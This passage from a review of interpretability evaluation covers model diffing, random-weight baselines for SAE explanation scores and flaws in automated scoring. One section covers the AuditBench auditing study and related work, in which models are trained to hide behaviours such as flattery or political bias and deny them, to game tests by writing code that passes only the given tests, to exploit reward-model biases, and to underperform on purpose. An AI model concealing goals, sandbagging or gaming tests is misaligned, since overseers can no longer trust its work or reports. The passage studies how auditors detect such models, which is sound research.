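Some of what the method finds is a by-product of the training data. In a model trained on false facts about both cakes and computer code, Kocher and colleagues grouped the tokens that rose together. One group contained baking terms and another coding terms. A third contained pieces of words in capitals, probably because the training documents had headings in capitals. In another model, with many planted biases, the method found tokens related to more than a third of the biases.

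*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) adapts crosscoders to narrow fine-tuning by prioritizing directions that differ between the base and fine-tuned models. In tests on ten models with planted changes, its crosscoder outperformed other SAE-based methods but only matched methods without an SAE. Its advantage is that it isolates directions researchers can edit, whereas a list of tokens doesn't show where in the model the change lies.

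Comparing only the models' answers can also work well. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected answers from pairs of models to 1,000 real user prompts. In one method, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and the researchers grouped and summarised these differences. In the other, the researchers ran the answers through a separate model with an SAE and looked for latents that fired more often on one model's answers. This SAE described the text of the answers, not the internals of the compared models.

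The language model and the SAE-based method were about equally good at predicting which model had written new answers. For a model trained on risky financial advice, both detected the harmful advice, but only the language model detected that the average answer length had fallen from 496 tokens to 68. The SAE-based descriptions were often too literal. For example, in a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model wrote that one version used more tables, while the SAE-based method reported more pipe and hyphen characters.

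Neither method found that another model had been trained to assume its user was female. Kempf and colleagues found that the model's answers never stated this assumption. A method that reads internal activations might have found it, so hidden changes like this are the best reason to prefer such methods even though they require more resources.

### Naming a hidden behaviour

Models that conceal their behaviour are a harder test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to admit these behaviours. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates a model and makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeds if any guess is right.

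The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the subject model's activations. It had another language model write many varied openings for the subject model to continue as plain text, which sometimes revealed things the subject model would hide in a conversation.

Tools that read or edit activations helped less, and their benefit depended on the model's training. For models trained on documents describing the behaviour and given the simpler of two kinds of training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger kind, they lowered it by 3.5 percentage points. The SAE tool was of little use overall but helped in particular cases. For one group of models that opposed AI regulation, it showed latents related to regulation and criticism of government, which raised the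 agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8. With the plain-text tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16.

Accurate explanations did not always lead the agent to the right answer. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE tool showed the agent latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. The tool also showed only the latents active in the altered model. Comparing them with those in the original model might have reduced the number of irrelevant latents.

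A failed audit can also mean that there was little to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed. The main AuditBench results come from larger models based on Llama 3.3 70B, all of which showed their behaviours more strongly than the original Llama model did.

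### Models trained to do the explaining

An activation oracle is an explainer that takes activations as input, rather than text, and answers questions about them in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains each oracle on about a million examples from an original model, then applies it to fine-tuned versions of that model without further training. In AuditBench, an activation oracle was one of the two strongest tools that used activations, and it improved on conversation alone for 8 of the 14 behaviours.

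An oracle's answer may be correct without revealing anything that the text doesn't. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. If it recovers the words "what a brilliant question", it can report flattery without finding a representation of an intention to flatter. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Oracles can also have blind spots for particular concepts, according to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

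Another approach is to train a model to describe its own weight changes. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, fine-tuned many copies of a model, changing each in a known way. They then trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes a fine-tuned copy describe how it has changed. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the method to Llama 3.3 70B and a much wider range of behaviours. They trained their main adapter on about 600 fine-tuned copies, then trained it further to favour accurate reports over invented ones.

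With this adapter, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool using activations. However, Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for the plain-text tool, which would reduce the adapter's lead to one point. The adapter may still be more convenient, since a single one works on many fine-tuned versions of the same original model.

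The adapter's output describes what a model does, but not necessarily why. One test model had learned 52 behaviours to exploit the biases of a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. With the adapter, 100 answers revealed 16 of these behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but none included the aim of getting higher scores. The answers also didn't identify which units had changed, so researchers would still need model diffing to find them.

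False reports are common too. On two models that deliberately underperformed, 33.0% of the adapter's responses mentioned underperformance of some kind, compared with 15.8% on AuditBench models, which did not have this behaviour. If one model in ten underperformed deliberately and these rates held, only about 19% of the responses mentioning underperformance would be correct.

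## Do the scores separate trained models from random ones?

Training turns random weights into a model that can write fluent text, which is a larger change than any later intervention makes. A score that measures what a model has learned should therefore be much lower for a null model, a comparison model with random weights and no learned structure. If the random and trained models get similar explanation scores, a small difference in scores between two trained models is hard to attribute to learning.

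### Randomising Pythia

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four other versions:

- **Step 0:** the model's own weights before its first training step.
- **Re-randomised, including embeddings:** every weight matrix replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix.
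- **Re-randomised, excluding embeddings:** the same, except that the model keeps its trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) and the matrix that turns its final vectors into predictions.
- **Control:** the trained model, with a new random vector in place of the embedding each time a token occurs.

In the control, the word "cat" enters the model as a different vector every time, so no unit can respond to it consistently. Any description of a unit should therefore score at chance.

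The researchers trained separate SAEs on the residual stream of each version, at every layer in the small models and every fourth layer in the largest. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE, used Llama 3.1 70B to describe them, and scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing, which tests whether marked tokens fit a description.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the AUROC curves of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance (0.5). In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap was narrower in larger models. Detection scores showed a similar pattern.

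Overlapping curves do not rule out a modest difference. If latents' scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, comparing two samples of 100 latents can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.08 or more. Heap and colleagues repeated the measurements with five random seeds, but only on the smallest model. Still, they found the similarity across several model sizes and layers, including in the two models for which they trained SAEs on ten times as much data.

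The scores also did not reflect large differences in SAE quality. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the researchers trained some SAEs with very small dictionaries and only four active latents per token, instead of the usual 32. These SAEs reconstructed the activations much less well, but their explanation scores were similar. Cutting the training data from a billion tokens to a million did lower the scores, particularly in later layers, so the scores are sensitive to some defects.

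### How a random network can produce describable latents

Text has structure before any model reads it. Most words are absent from most passages, and the words that are present say a lot about the subject. A random network can pass this structure on. Suppose an activation vector is a sum of a few features plus some noise, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$, where the columns of *D* are the features' directions and **z** is a list of mostly zero activations. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

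$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z} + W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

The directions have changed from *D* to *WD*, but **z** is the same, so each feature is active on the same text as before. An SAE trained on the new vectors can learn the new directions, as long as *W* does not merge the old ones. A transformer's residual stream makes this easier, because the current token's embedding remains part of the sum.

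A random network might also make its activations sparser than its inputs. Heap and colleagues generated artificial data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with five features active on average, and passed it through a random two-layer MLP. They did the same with Gaussian noise, which has no such features. SAEs could represent the structured inputs with far fewer active latents than the noise, but the difference was small after both had passed through the MLP. GloVe word vectors also became easier to represent sparsely after passing through a random MLP.

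The researchers leave open which effect matters more in transformers. Their control suggests that sparsity alone is not enough for a high score. The control model kept all its trained layers and still scored near chance, while networks with no trained weights scored well. The scores depended more on whether each token had a consistent embedding than on whether the model was trained.

The latents fit this explanation. In a re-randomised model with 6.9 billion parameters, one latent fires on the token "Christian" regardless of its meaning, both in the name Hans Christian Andersen and in "Christian leaders". Another fires on "small" but not on "large" in one of its top passages, yet the explainer described it as responding to adjectives of size. Fuzzing would rarely expose this mistake, because a randomly marked token is unlikely to be another adjective of size. Descriptions can therefore make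 a random network's latents seem more abstract than they are, so reading the descriptions is not a safe substitute for the missing comparison.

### Token entropy

To look for differences that the scores missed, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens. They added up a latent's activation on each token *t* in the passages used to write its description, divided by the total to get a share $p_t$, and computed the entropy:

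$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that is active only on "small" has an entropy of 0, while one that is equally active on "small", "large", "tiny" and "huge" has an entropy of 2 bits.

In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models, entropy was generally lower, and the latents did not become more complex in later layers. The control had the highest entropy because its latents fired on unrelated tokens. High entropy therefore doesn't show that a latent is abstract, since the latent may be incoherent.

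Entropy and explanation score together separate the three cases better. In the largest model, the control's latents had high entropy and low scores. In the randomised versions, latents that fired on more kinds of token were harder to describe. This trend was weaker in the trained version, which also had latents with high entropy and high scores. These latents respond to many different words that fit one description, as a latent for a learned concept would. They are hard to see in the average score because it also includes all the single-token latents.

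Entropy doesn't measure whether a latent depends on context. Anthropic's one-layer transformer had latents for "the" in mathematical writing, which have to take account of the surrounding text. A latent that fired only on "the" in such writing would have an entropy of 0, the same as one that fired on every "the". Heap and colleagues therefore treat entropy as a first attempt at measuring abstractness. A stricter test for single-token latents would check whether the latent also fires on the same token in other contexts.

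### Two settings where a gap appeared

Anthropic's researchers compared trained and random weights in the same one-layer model in 2023. They shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, trained a new dictionary on the shuffled model's activations, and examined the resulting latents. Many of these latents responded to single tokens such as "span" and "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not interpret them sensibly. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone. According to Heap and colleagues, explanation scores also distinguished the trained model from the shuffled one.

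This agrees with the larger gap that Heap and colleagues found in small models, but the studies differ in more than model size. Anthropic applied its dictionaries to MLP activations, which include the token's embedding less directly than the residual stream does. Its scorer also had to predict how active a latent was on each token, in passages from across the activation range, whereas a fuzzing scorer only judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. A harder test might have shown a gap in the larger models too.

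The other contrast comes from Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), who trained SAEs on language models that had learned from transcripts of chess and Othello games in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. Researchers know in advance many of the features a good SAE should find in these games, such as "there is a knight on F3". Heap and colleagues report that the SAEs extracted meaningful structure considerably better from the trained chess models than from models with random weights.

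Heap and colleagues attribute this to the data. In language, a useful concept often coincides with a rare word, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare or correspond to any particular token. A latent for a knight on F3 has to stay active while the knight is there, through many later moves that don't involve it. A random network hasn't been trained to keep track of this. But the measure also differed, because Karvonen and colleagues compared latents with the actual board position and did not need a written description. The contrast may show that a test against known facts can detect learning when explanation scores cannot.

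### SAEs that are partly random

Heap and colleagues randomised the subject model and trained the SAE as usual. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead used trained subject models and restricted what the SAEs could learn.

They first tested ordinary SAEs on synthetic data with known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation vector combined about 20 of them. The SAEs matched the data in their number of latents and in how many were active at once. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, SAEs of all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. But the TopK design recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

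When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other SAEs recovered almost none. One of them, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8, even though it explained about 67% of the variance. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from a dictionary that is mostly wrong. The features in this test were independent of one another, unlike those in real text, and TopK's advantage did not carry over to real models.

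For real activations, the researchers compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted kinds. An SAE with a frozen decoder keeps its initial random decoder directions throughout training. One with a soft-frozen decoder can change these directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. One with a frozen encoder keeps its random encoder weights and learns only the decoder and the firing thresholds.

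GPT-4o-mini described 200 latents from each Gemma 2 2B SAE and judged which new passages activated them. The soft-frozen SAEs scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones scored 0.90. Chanin's noise threshold of 0.016 applies to averages over 1,000 latents. With 200 latents it would be roughly $\sqrt{5}$ times larger, about 0.036, so a gap of 0.03 in a single run may be noise.

The result is weaker evidence about randomness than it first appears. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any one direction at right angles to the start, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. A soft-frozen latent can therefore move a long way towards a real feature. The researchers calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within the permitted range of any latent, but a latent need not match a feature exactly to fire on the right text. Its encoder is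 also free to learn, and the explanation score depends only on when the latent fires.

Freezing the encoder is the harsher test of the score, and scores fell. Only about 30% of the latents in the frozen-encoder BatchTopK SAE scored above 0.7. Some random encoder directions still pick out describable text, and the dictionary has more than 73,000 latents, so a reader who looked only at the best ones would find many convincing examples.

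Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs on other standard measures. The table gives their averages over three seeds for the BatchTopK design, with the researchers' preferred initialisation for each restricted SAE. Probing tests how well a single latent detects a concept such as a text's language. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

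| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE throughout. The paper's headline comparison uses the frozen decoder's score for probing (0.69) and the soft-frozen decoder's score for causal editing (0.73). Across three layers and models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, so it would be more accurate to say that the baselines come "close to" the trained SAEs than that they "match" them. The margins are still small for SAEs whose main parts are random or nearly so, and a high score on any of these measures is poor evidence that an SAE has found the subject model's own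 features.

### Are the scores wrong?

The scores in these experiments are arguably correct. A latent that fires on "small" is easy to describe, and an accurate description of it deserves a high score whether or not the network was trained. Heap and colleagues accept that a random network performs a simple computation, preserving the sparse structure of its input, and that an SAE might describe this faithfully. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models. On this view, the mistake is to infer that the model learned a feature because the feature's description is accurate. The score would then still measure how describable units are, but it could not show whether training produced something new, which is what researchers studying interventions usually want to know.

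The experiments also concern latents, which come from a trained SAE. Heap and colleagues randomised a transformer but still trained an SAE to search its activations for sparse structure. Neurons are not the product of such a search, and they do not automatically score well. The dense models that Korznikov and colleagues trained scored at most 0.667, against 0.866 for their Sparse Transformer, so the score does not give nearly everything a high value.

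But the four models in that comparison were all trained, so it does not separate the effect of the sparse design from the effect of learning. An untrained version would have the same limit on how many neurons can fire. A neuron with random incoming weights would then fire only on the few tokens whose vectors happened to align with those weights, and the explainer might find those tokens easy to name in children's stories, which have a small vocabulary. If untrained sparse neurons scored 0.85, most of the gain would come from the limit on firing, whereas a score of 0.6 would make the case that the model learned specialised neurons much stronger. Testing this would only require scoring a randomly initialised sparse model.

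### Using a null model to judge an intervention

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" (2023) includes a comparison that illustrates how a null model can change how we interpret a gain. The older logit lens interprets a vector inside a language model by converting it directly into the tokens it makes more likely. The tuned lens first applies a correction learned for the vector's layer. The paper uses both to list the top tokens for vectors taken from the weights of a small Pythia model, and scores each list by how similar its tokens are in meaning. It then repeats the procedure on a null model, made by shuffling the numbers in the weight matrices.

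| Source of the vectors | Lens | Real weights | Shuffled weights | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Logit | 0.116 | 0.070 | 0.047 |
| Attention | Tuned | 0.167 | 0.116 | 0.051 |
| MLP output | Logit | 0.080 | 0.069 | 0.011 |
| MLP output | Tuned | 0.163 | 0.153 | 0.010 |

For the MLP vectors, the tuned lens doubled the score of the real weights. It more than doubled the score of the shuffled weights, and the gap between the two did not grow. Without the shuffled weights for comparison, the result would have looked like a large improvement in interpretability.

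A change to a model's architecture can raise scores in the same way, so each version needs its own null model. If $S$ is a trained model's average score and $N$ is the score of its randomised counterpart, the part of the gain that depends on learning is

$$(S_{\text{new}} - N_{\text{new}}) - (S_{\text{old}} - N_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose a new architecture raises the average score from 0.75 to 0.82, and the randomised versions of the old and new models score 0.72 and 0.80. The average has risen by 0.07, but the trained model's margin over its randomised version has fallen from 0.03 to 0.02. The new model's units may still be easier to describe, which can be useful, but the result isn't evidence that it has learned clearer concepts. Subtracting the randomised score becomes unreliable when scores are near their maximum, because the trained model then has little room to score higher than its randomised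 version.

The null model has to match the trained model in everything except the learned weights, including any limit on how many neurons can fire. Heap and colleagues found that models re-randomised with the trained weights' mean and variance resembled trained models more closely than models at step 0 did, probably because training changes the size of the weights. Matching the size therefore makes the test stricter. Keeping the trained embeddings also makes it stricter, because any remaining gap must come from what the layers do with them. A study that refits SAEs has to refit them on the null models too. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues recommend training their three restricted SAEs on the same data as any new SAE design and reporting the gap on each measure separately.

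Subtracting the null model's score adds little when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. The two versions have nearly the same architecture and weight sizes, so their null models would score about the same and cancel out. A null model still helps show how far the score can move. If a trained model scores 0.80 and its randomised version scores 0.78, erasing everything the model learned lowers the score by only 0.02. An unchanged score after fine-tuning would then be almost no evidence that the model's internals stayed the same.

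## How can an automatically written explanation be checked?

A high explanation score can mislead in three ways. The scorer may have found the right answers without using the explanation. The explanation may fit the examples the explainer saw but not the other text that activates the unit. Or it may correctly predict when the unit is active but give a wrong idea of what the unit does in the model. A check that catches one of these errors will often miss the others.

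### Test items that give away the answer

Neuronpedia is a public website that stores explanations of SAE latents and the tests used to score those explanations. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen examined 1,001 stored fuzzing tests for 500 random latents from an SAE for GPT-2 small. In a typical test, a language model judged whether the marked tokens fitted the explanation in each of 25 short passages, 20 of which activated the latent.

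Chen compared these judgements with a rule that ignores both the explanation and the words. The rule outputs "yes" if the middle token of the passage is marked and "no" otherwise. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models averaged 0.838.

The rule succeeds because of how the pipeline builds the passages. Each is 17 tokens long, and the pipeline cuts active passages around the latent's strongest activation, which falls on the ninth token 91.3% of the time. The ninth token of an active passage is therefore nearly always marked. An inactive passage has no activations to mark, so the pipeline chooses positions at random. It uses the same random seed each time, so the marks land on the same positions in all of a latent's inactive passages, and almost never on the ninth token.

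The number of marked tokens also reveals which passages are active. In active passages, the pipeline marks only tokens with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation, an average of 1.9 tokens. In inactive passages, it marks as many tokens as have any activation in the average active passage, which is 3.6. A rule that uses only the number of marks scored 0.969.

Other pipelines have different versions of the problem. By default, the current version of delphi no longer centres its passages, but it marks the 25th of 32 tokens in every inactive passage. A rule that answers "yes" unless that token is marked scored 0.978. Neuronpedia's newer tests for Gemma 2 2B use passages of 127 tokens, and the middle-token rule scored only 0.552 on them. A rule that counts the marks still scored 0.981, while the language models scored 0.794, although this result covers only 12 latents. Detection tests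 have no marks, so these rules do not apply to them.

Neuronpedia does not store which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the pipeline's code and inferred which version of the code Neuronpedia had used. An error there would affect only the positions of the marks in inactive passages. If those positions had been random, the middle-token rule would have scored 0.880 and beaten the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 tests. The counting rule is safer evidence because it does not depend on the positions.

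A rule's high score shows that a scorer could succeed without the explanation, but the language models may still have used it. They were usually right in the few cases where the middle token suggested the wrong answer. Each of three scorers accepted 9 or 10 of 11 active passages with no mark in the middle, and rejected all five inactive passages that had one. However, the scorers did somewhat better on latents for which the number of marks was more revealing. They may have used the count, or sharply firing latents may be easier to judge.

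The risk is greater for a scorer trained on such passages. Chen trained a small model to predict which tokens activate a latent. On unseen latents, it reached a correlation of 0.526 when trained with explanations and 0.438 when trained without them. When Chen removed the position clue from the passages, the correlation for the model trained with explanations fell to 0.193.

### Shuffled explanations and matched marks

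One control is to give each unit another unit's explanation. If a scorer ignores explanations, its score will not drop. Chen ran this control on 49 latents, using new 64-token passages in which the strongest activation could fall anywhere. The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. With shuffled explanations, simulation scores fell from 0.331 to 0.013 for Jev and from 0.194 to 0.019 for Llama 3.1 8B, so both models were using the explanations.

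A scorer can pass this control while relying on a clue. Suppose it rejects every passage whose subject doesn't fit the explanation and judges the rest by the position of the marks. With a shuffled explanation about baseball, it would reject all the passages about cooking and score at chance. With the correct explanation, it would get most answers right from the marks. Researchers therefore also need to report the best score that a rule can reach on the same items without the explanation. Jev beat all such rules on the new passages. Llama's score was not clearly better than that of a rule that predicts activity at a single position. That rule had an unfair advantage, though, because Chen used the true activations to choose the position for each latent.

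It would be better to remove the clue. Chen proves that no rule that reads only the marks can exceed

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \text{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently the marks are distributed in active and inactive passages. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Suppose every inactive passage has four marks, and 20% of active passages do. TV is then 0.8, and the rule "yes unless there are four marks" reaches the limit of 0.9. If each inactive passage copied its marks from a random active passage for the same latent, TV would be 0 on average and the rule would score 0.5. Chen has not yet built and tested such items.

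A clue that raises all scores equally would leave the ranking of latents unchanged. Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's passages had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on the new passages, and 0.51 with the scores of a rule that always predicts activity in the middle. Chen concludes that the clue influenced the scores, but found no evidence that it reordered the latents. The average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, although the new passages were also longer and included a different share of inactive text. The test could have missed a partial reordering, since it used 49 latents from one SAE and one commercial scorer whose design is undisclosed.

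### Finding the passage or finding the token

Simulation scores have a related weakness because they pool the tokens from all passages. A scorer can get a positive correlation by recognising which passages activate a unit, without locating the active tokens. In OpenAI's published test sets for GPT-2 XL, the five passages that activate a neuron most come first. On 400 neurons, a rule that predicted activity on every token of those five passages and nowhere else scored 0.227, while GPT-4 scored 0.160. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the passages, so it cannot have used this rule, but the result shows how much of the score depends on the choice of passage.

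The correlation *r* can be split into two parts:

$$r = \sqrt{B\hat B}\;r_b + \sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)}\;r_w$$

Here $r_b$ is the correlation between the true and predicted passage averages, and $r_w$ is the correlation between the true and predicted activations after subtracting each passage's average. The share of the variance that lies between passages is $B$ for the true activations and $\hat B$ for the predictions. A scorer that predicts one value for all the tokens in a passage has $\hat B = 1$, so the second term is zero. If $B$ is 0.25 and this scorer predicts the passage averages perfectly, it scores 0.5 even though it can't tell which tokens in a passage are active.

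Of Jev's score of 0.331 on the new passages, 0.285 came from finding the right tokens within passages and 0.045 came from differences between passages. On the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, Jev scored 0.197, which was 0.037 more than GPT-4, but 0.027 of that lead came from differences between passages. Someone who looked only at the total would overestimate how much better Jev was than GPT-4 at locating the activity within a passage.

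### Explanations that fit only the examples shown

Even a scorer that relies entirely on the explanation can test it only on the passages the scorer receives. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), a study of an earlier Google language model, showed that explanations depend on the dataset that supplies the top-activating examples. Suppose a neuron fires on footballers' names and on chemical compounds. In a collection of sports news, all its top passages would be about footballers, and new passages from the same collection would confirm the explanation "names of footballers". Only text from other sources could show that the explanation omits chemical compounds.

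The test is even weaker if it reuses the explainer's examples. In the version of delphi that Chen examined, 10 of the 50 test passages that activated each latent had also been given to the explainer, because the software draws the explainer's examples and the test passages with the same random seed.

Testing an explanation on newly written text avoids both problems. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested some of OpenAI's best explanations this way. They randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and wrote a sentence around each one. They then checked how many of these sentences activated the neuron. To find activity the explanation missed, they also searched a large corpus for text that activated the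 neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the text fitted the explanation.

On average, only 64% of the text that fitted an explanation activated the neuron (precision), and 50% of the text that activated the neuron fitted the explanation (recall). The average F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56, compared with 0 for explanations paired with random neurons. One neuron's explanation was "years, specifically four-digit years", but the neuron fired on 1959 and not on 2003, and it also fired in a sentence about revamping a website.

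Among these 300 explanations, OpenAI's scores were nearly unrelated to the F1 scores (correlation −0.1). This is partly to be expected, because all the OpenAI scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range weakens any correlation. The new test also counted any activation above zero, while OpenAI's explainer had seen only the passages that activated each neuron most. The low recall may therefore reflect weak activations that the explanations never covered. The low precision is harder to attribute to the test, because the neuron often did not activate on clear examples of what the explanation described.

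### How a wrong explanation gets a high score

OpenAI computed its scores on ten passages per neuron, five that activated the neuron most and five random ones. Huang and colleagues show why such a test seldom detects an explanation that is too broad. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top passages all contain "2000", so the explanation fits them. A scorer would make a visible mistake only if one of the random passages contained "2001". If a share *p* of passages contain it, the probability of this is

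$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

For *p* = 0.1%, that is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of tests, the explanation would look perfect, even though half the years it names do not activate the neuron.

Oikarinen and colleagues later gave the same explanation for the gap between OpenAI's scores and the F1 scores, which is that a sample dominated by top passages mainly measures recall at high activations. Their analysis therefore did not overturn the finding, and the problem is in the sample as well as in the explanations.

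They also warn against relying on generated text alone, because it cannot show that an explanation is too narrow. Huang and colleagues checked for this by searching ordinary text.

Vague wording is also a problem for any test of this kind. One of OpenAI's explanations is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether a question mark counts. More than 30% of the explanations contain "related to". Two scorers who interpret such a phrase differently will give the same explanation different scores. Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences from their tests, so their figures do not reflect this problem. They suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language.

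### Units with known meanings

Researchers can test the whole procedure on cases where they already know the right answer. Schwettmann and colleagues built *FIND* (2023), a benchmark of functions with known descriptions, for this purpose. An explainer that cannot describe a simple known function is unlikely to do better on a neuron. Researchers can similarly test methods that look for differences between models by using models they have deliberately changed through fine-tuning.

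Some neurons in real models also have a known meaning. In an image classifier, each neuron in the last layer represents one of the categories the model was trained to recognise. Oikarinen and colleagues used such neurons to test scoring methods. They scored every possible pairing of a neuron with a concept, then measured how consistently the correct pairs scored higher than the incorrect ones. A perfect scoring method would get 1 on this test, and guessing would get about 0.

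The table combines these results with those of the researchers' two sanity checks, one of which deletes correct labels while the other adds wrong ones. The middle columns give the share of neurons for which the score fell by at least 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when labels were added | Ranking of known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, random sample | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
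| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |

Balanced accuracy and AUROC, the usual scores for detection and fuzzing, miss many descriptions that are too broad, mainly when the neuron is rarely active. For simulated neurons active on more than 10% of inputs, adding wrong labels lowered every score except recall. Nearly all SAE latents are rarely active, so the choice of score matters especially for them.

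These checks add or delete labels at random, whereas real explanations go wrong in meaningful ways, such as "animals" for a neuron that responds to dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test for broad descriptions with real broader categories and got essentially the same results. They present the checks as a minimum requirement, and flawed test items can still distort a score that passes them. For example, correlation does best in the table, but a rule that always predicts activity on the middle token reached an average correlation of 0.732 on Neuronpedia's stored passages.

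Success on known cases shows that a method can find a simple description where one exists, but the method might also produce one where none exists. A last-layer neuron has a short, correct description by design, while a neuron in a middle layer may have none. Failure on known cases is still a good reason to distrust a method elsewhere.

### Human raters

Most studies that ask people to judge an explanation show them only the inputs that activate the unit most. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this measures only recall at high activations. Raters who see ten pictures of dogs will agree that "animal" fits all of them, even if the unit responds only to dogs.

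A better test would estimate the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the concept across the whole dataset. Labeling every image would cost about $600 per explanation for 50,000 images. The final version of the study, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), reduces this to $2.16 by choosing the images more carefully and making better use of the ratings.

Most concepts are rare, so a random sample of images may not contain the concept at all. The researchers therefore favour images that contribute most to the correlation. For image *i*, the ideal probability of selection is

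$$q_i \propto |\bar a_i\,\bar c_i|$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's activation and $\bar c_i$ the label for the concept, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Nobody knows the labels beforehand, so SigLIP, a model trained to match images with text, estimates them. To correct for the uneven selection, an image that is ten times as likely to appear counts for a tenth as much.

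The paid online raters gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time. If 1% of images contain a concept, a rater with this error rate correctly marks 0.77% of all images and wrongly marks 22.8%, so only about 3% of the marked images contain it. Even a neuron that fires exactly when the concept is present would have a correlation of only 0.13 with one rater's labels. If half of the images contained the concept, the correlation would be 0.54.

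To limit the effect of rating errors, the researchers use Bayes' rule to combine several ratings of an image with a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 5%, three "yes" ratings out of three raise the probability to 66%, but two out of three raise it to only 15%. A majority vote would treat the image as a certain example in both cases.

With these methods, the researchers tested five ways of explaining 100 neurons in each of two image models. For each neuron and explanation, they collected three ratings on each of 180 images. The best of the five, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of only about 0.2. Two methods that use language models to write detailed explanations did no better than simpler ones. The researchers attribute this to those methods' focus on the strongest activations, which makes the explanations too specific.

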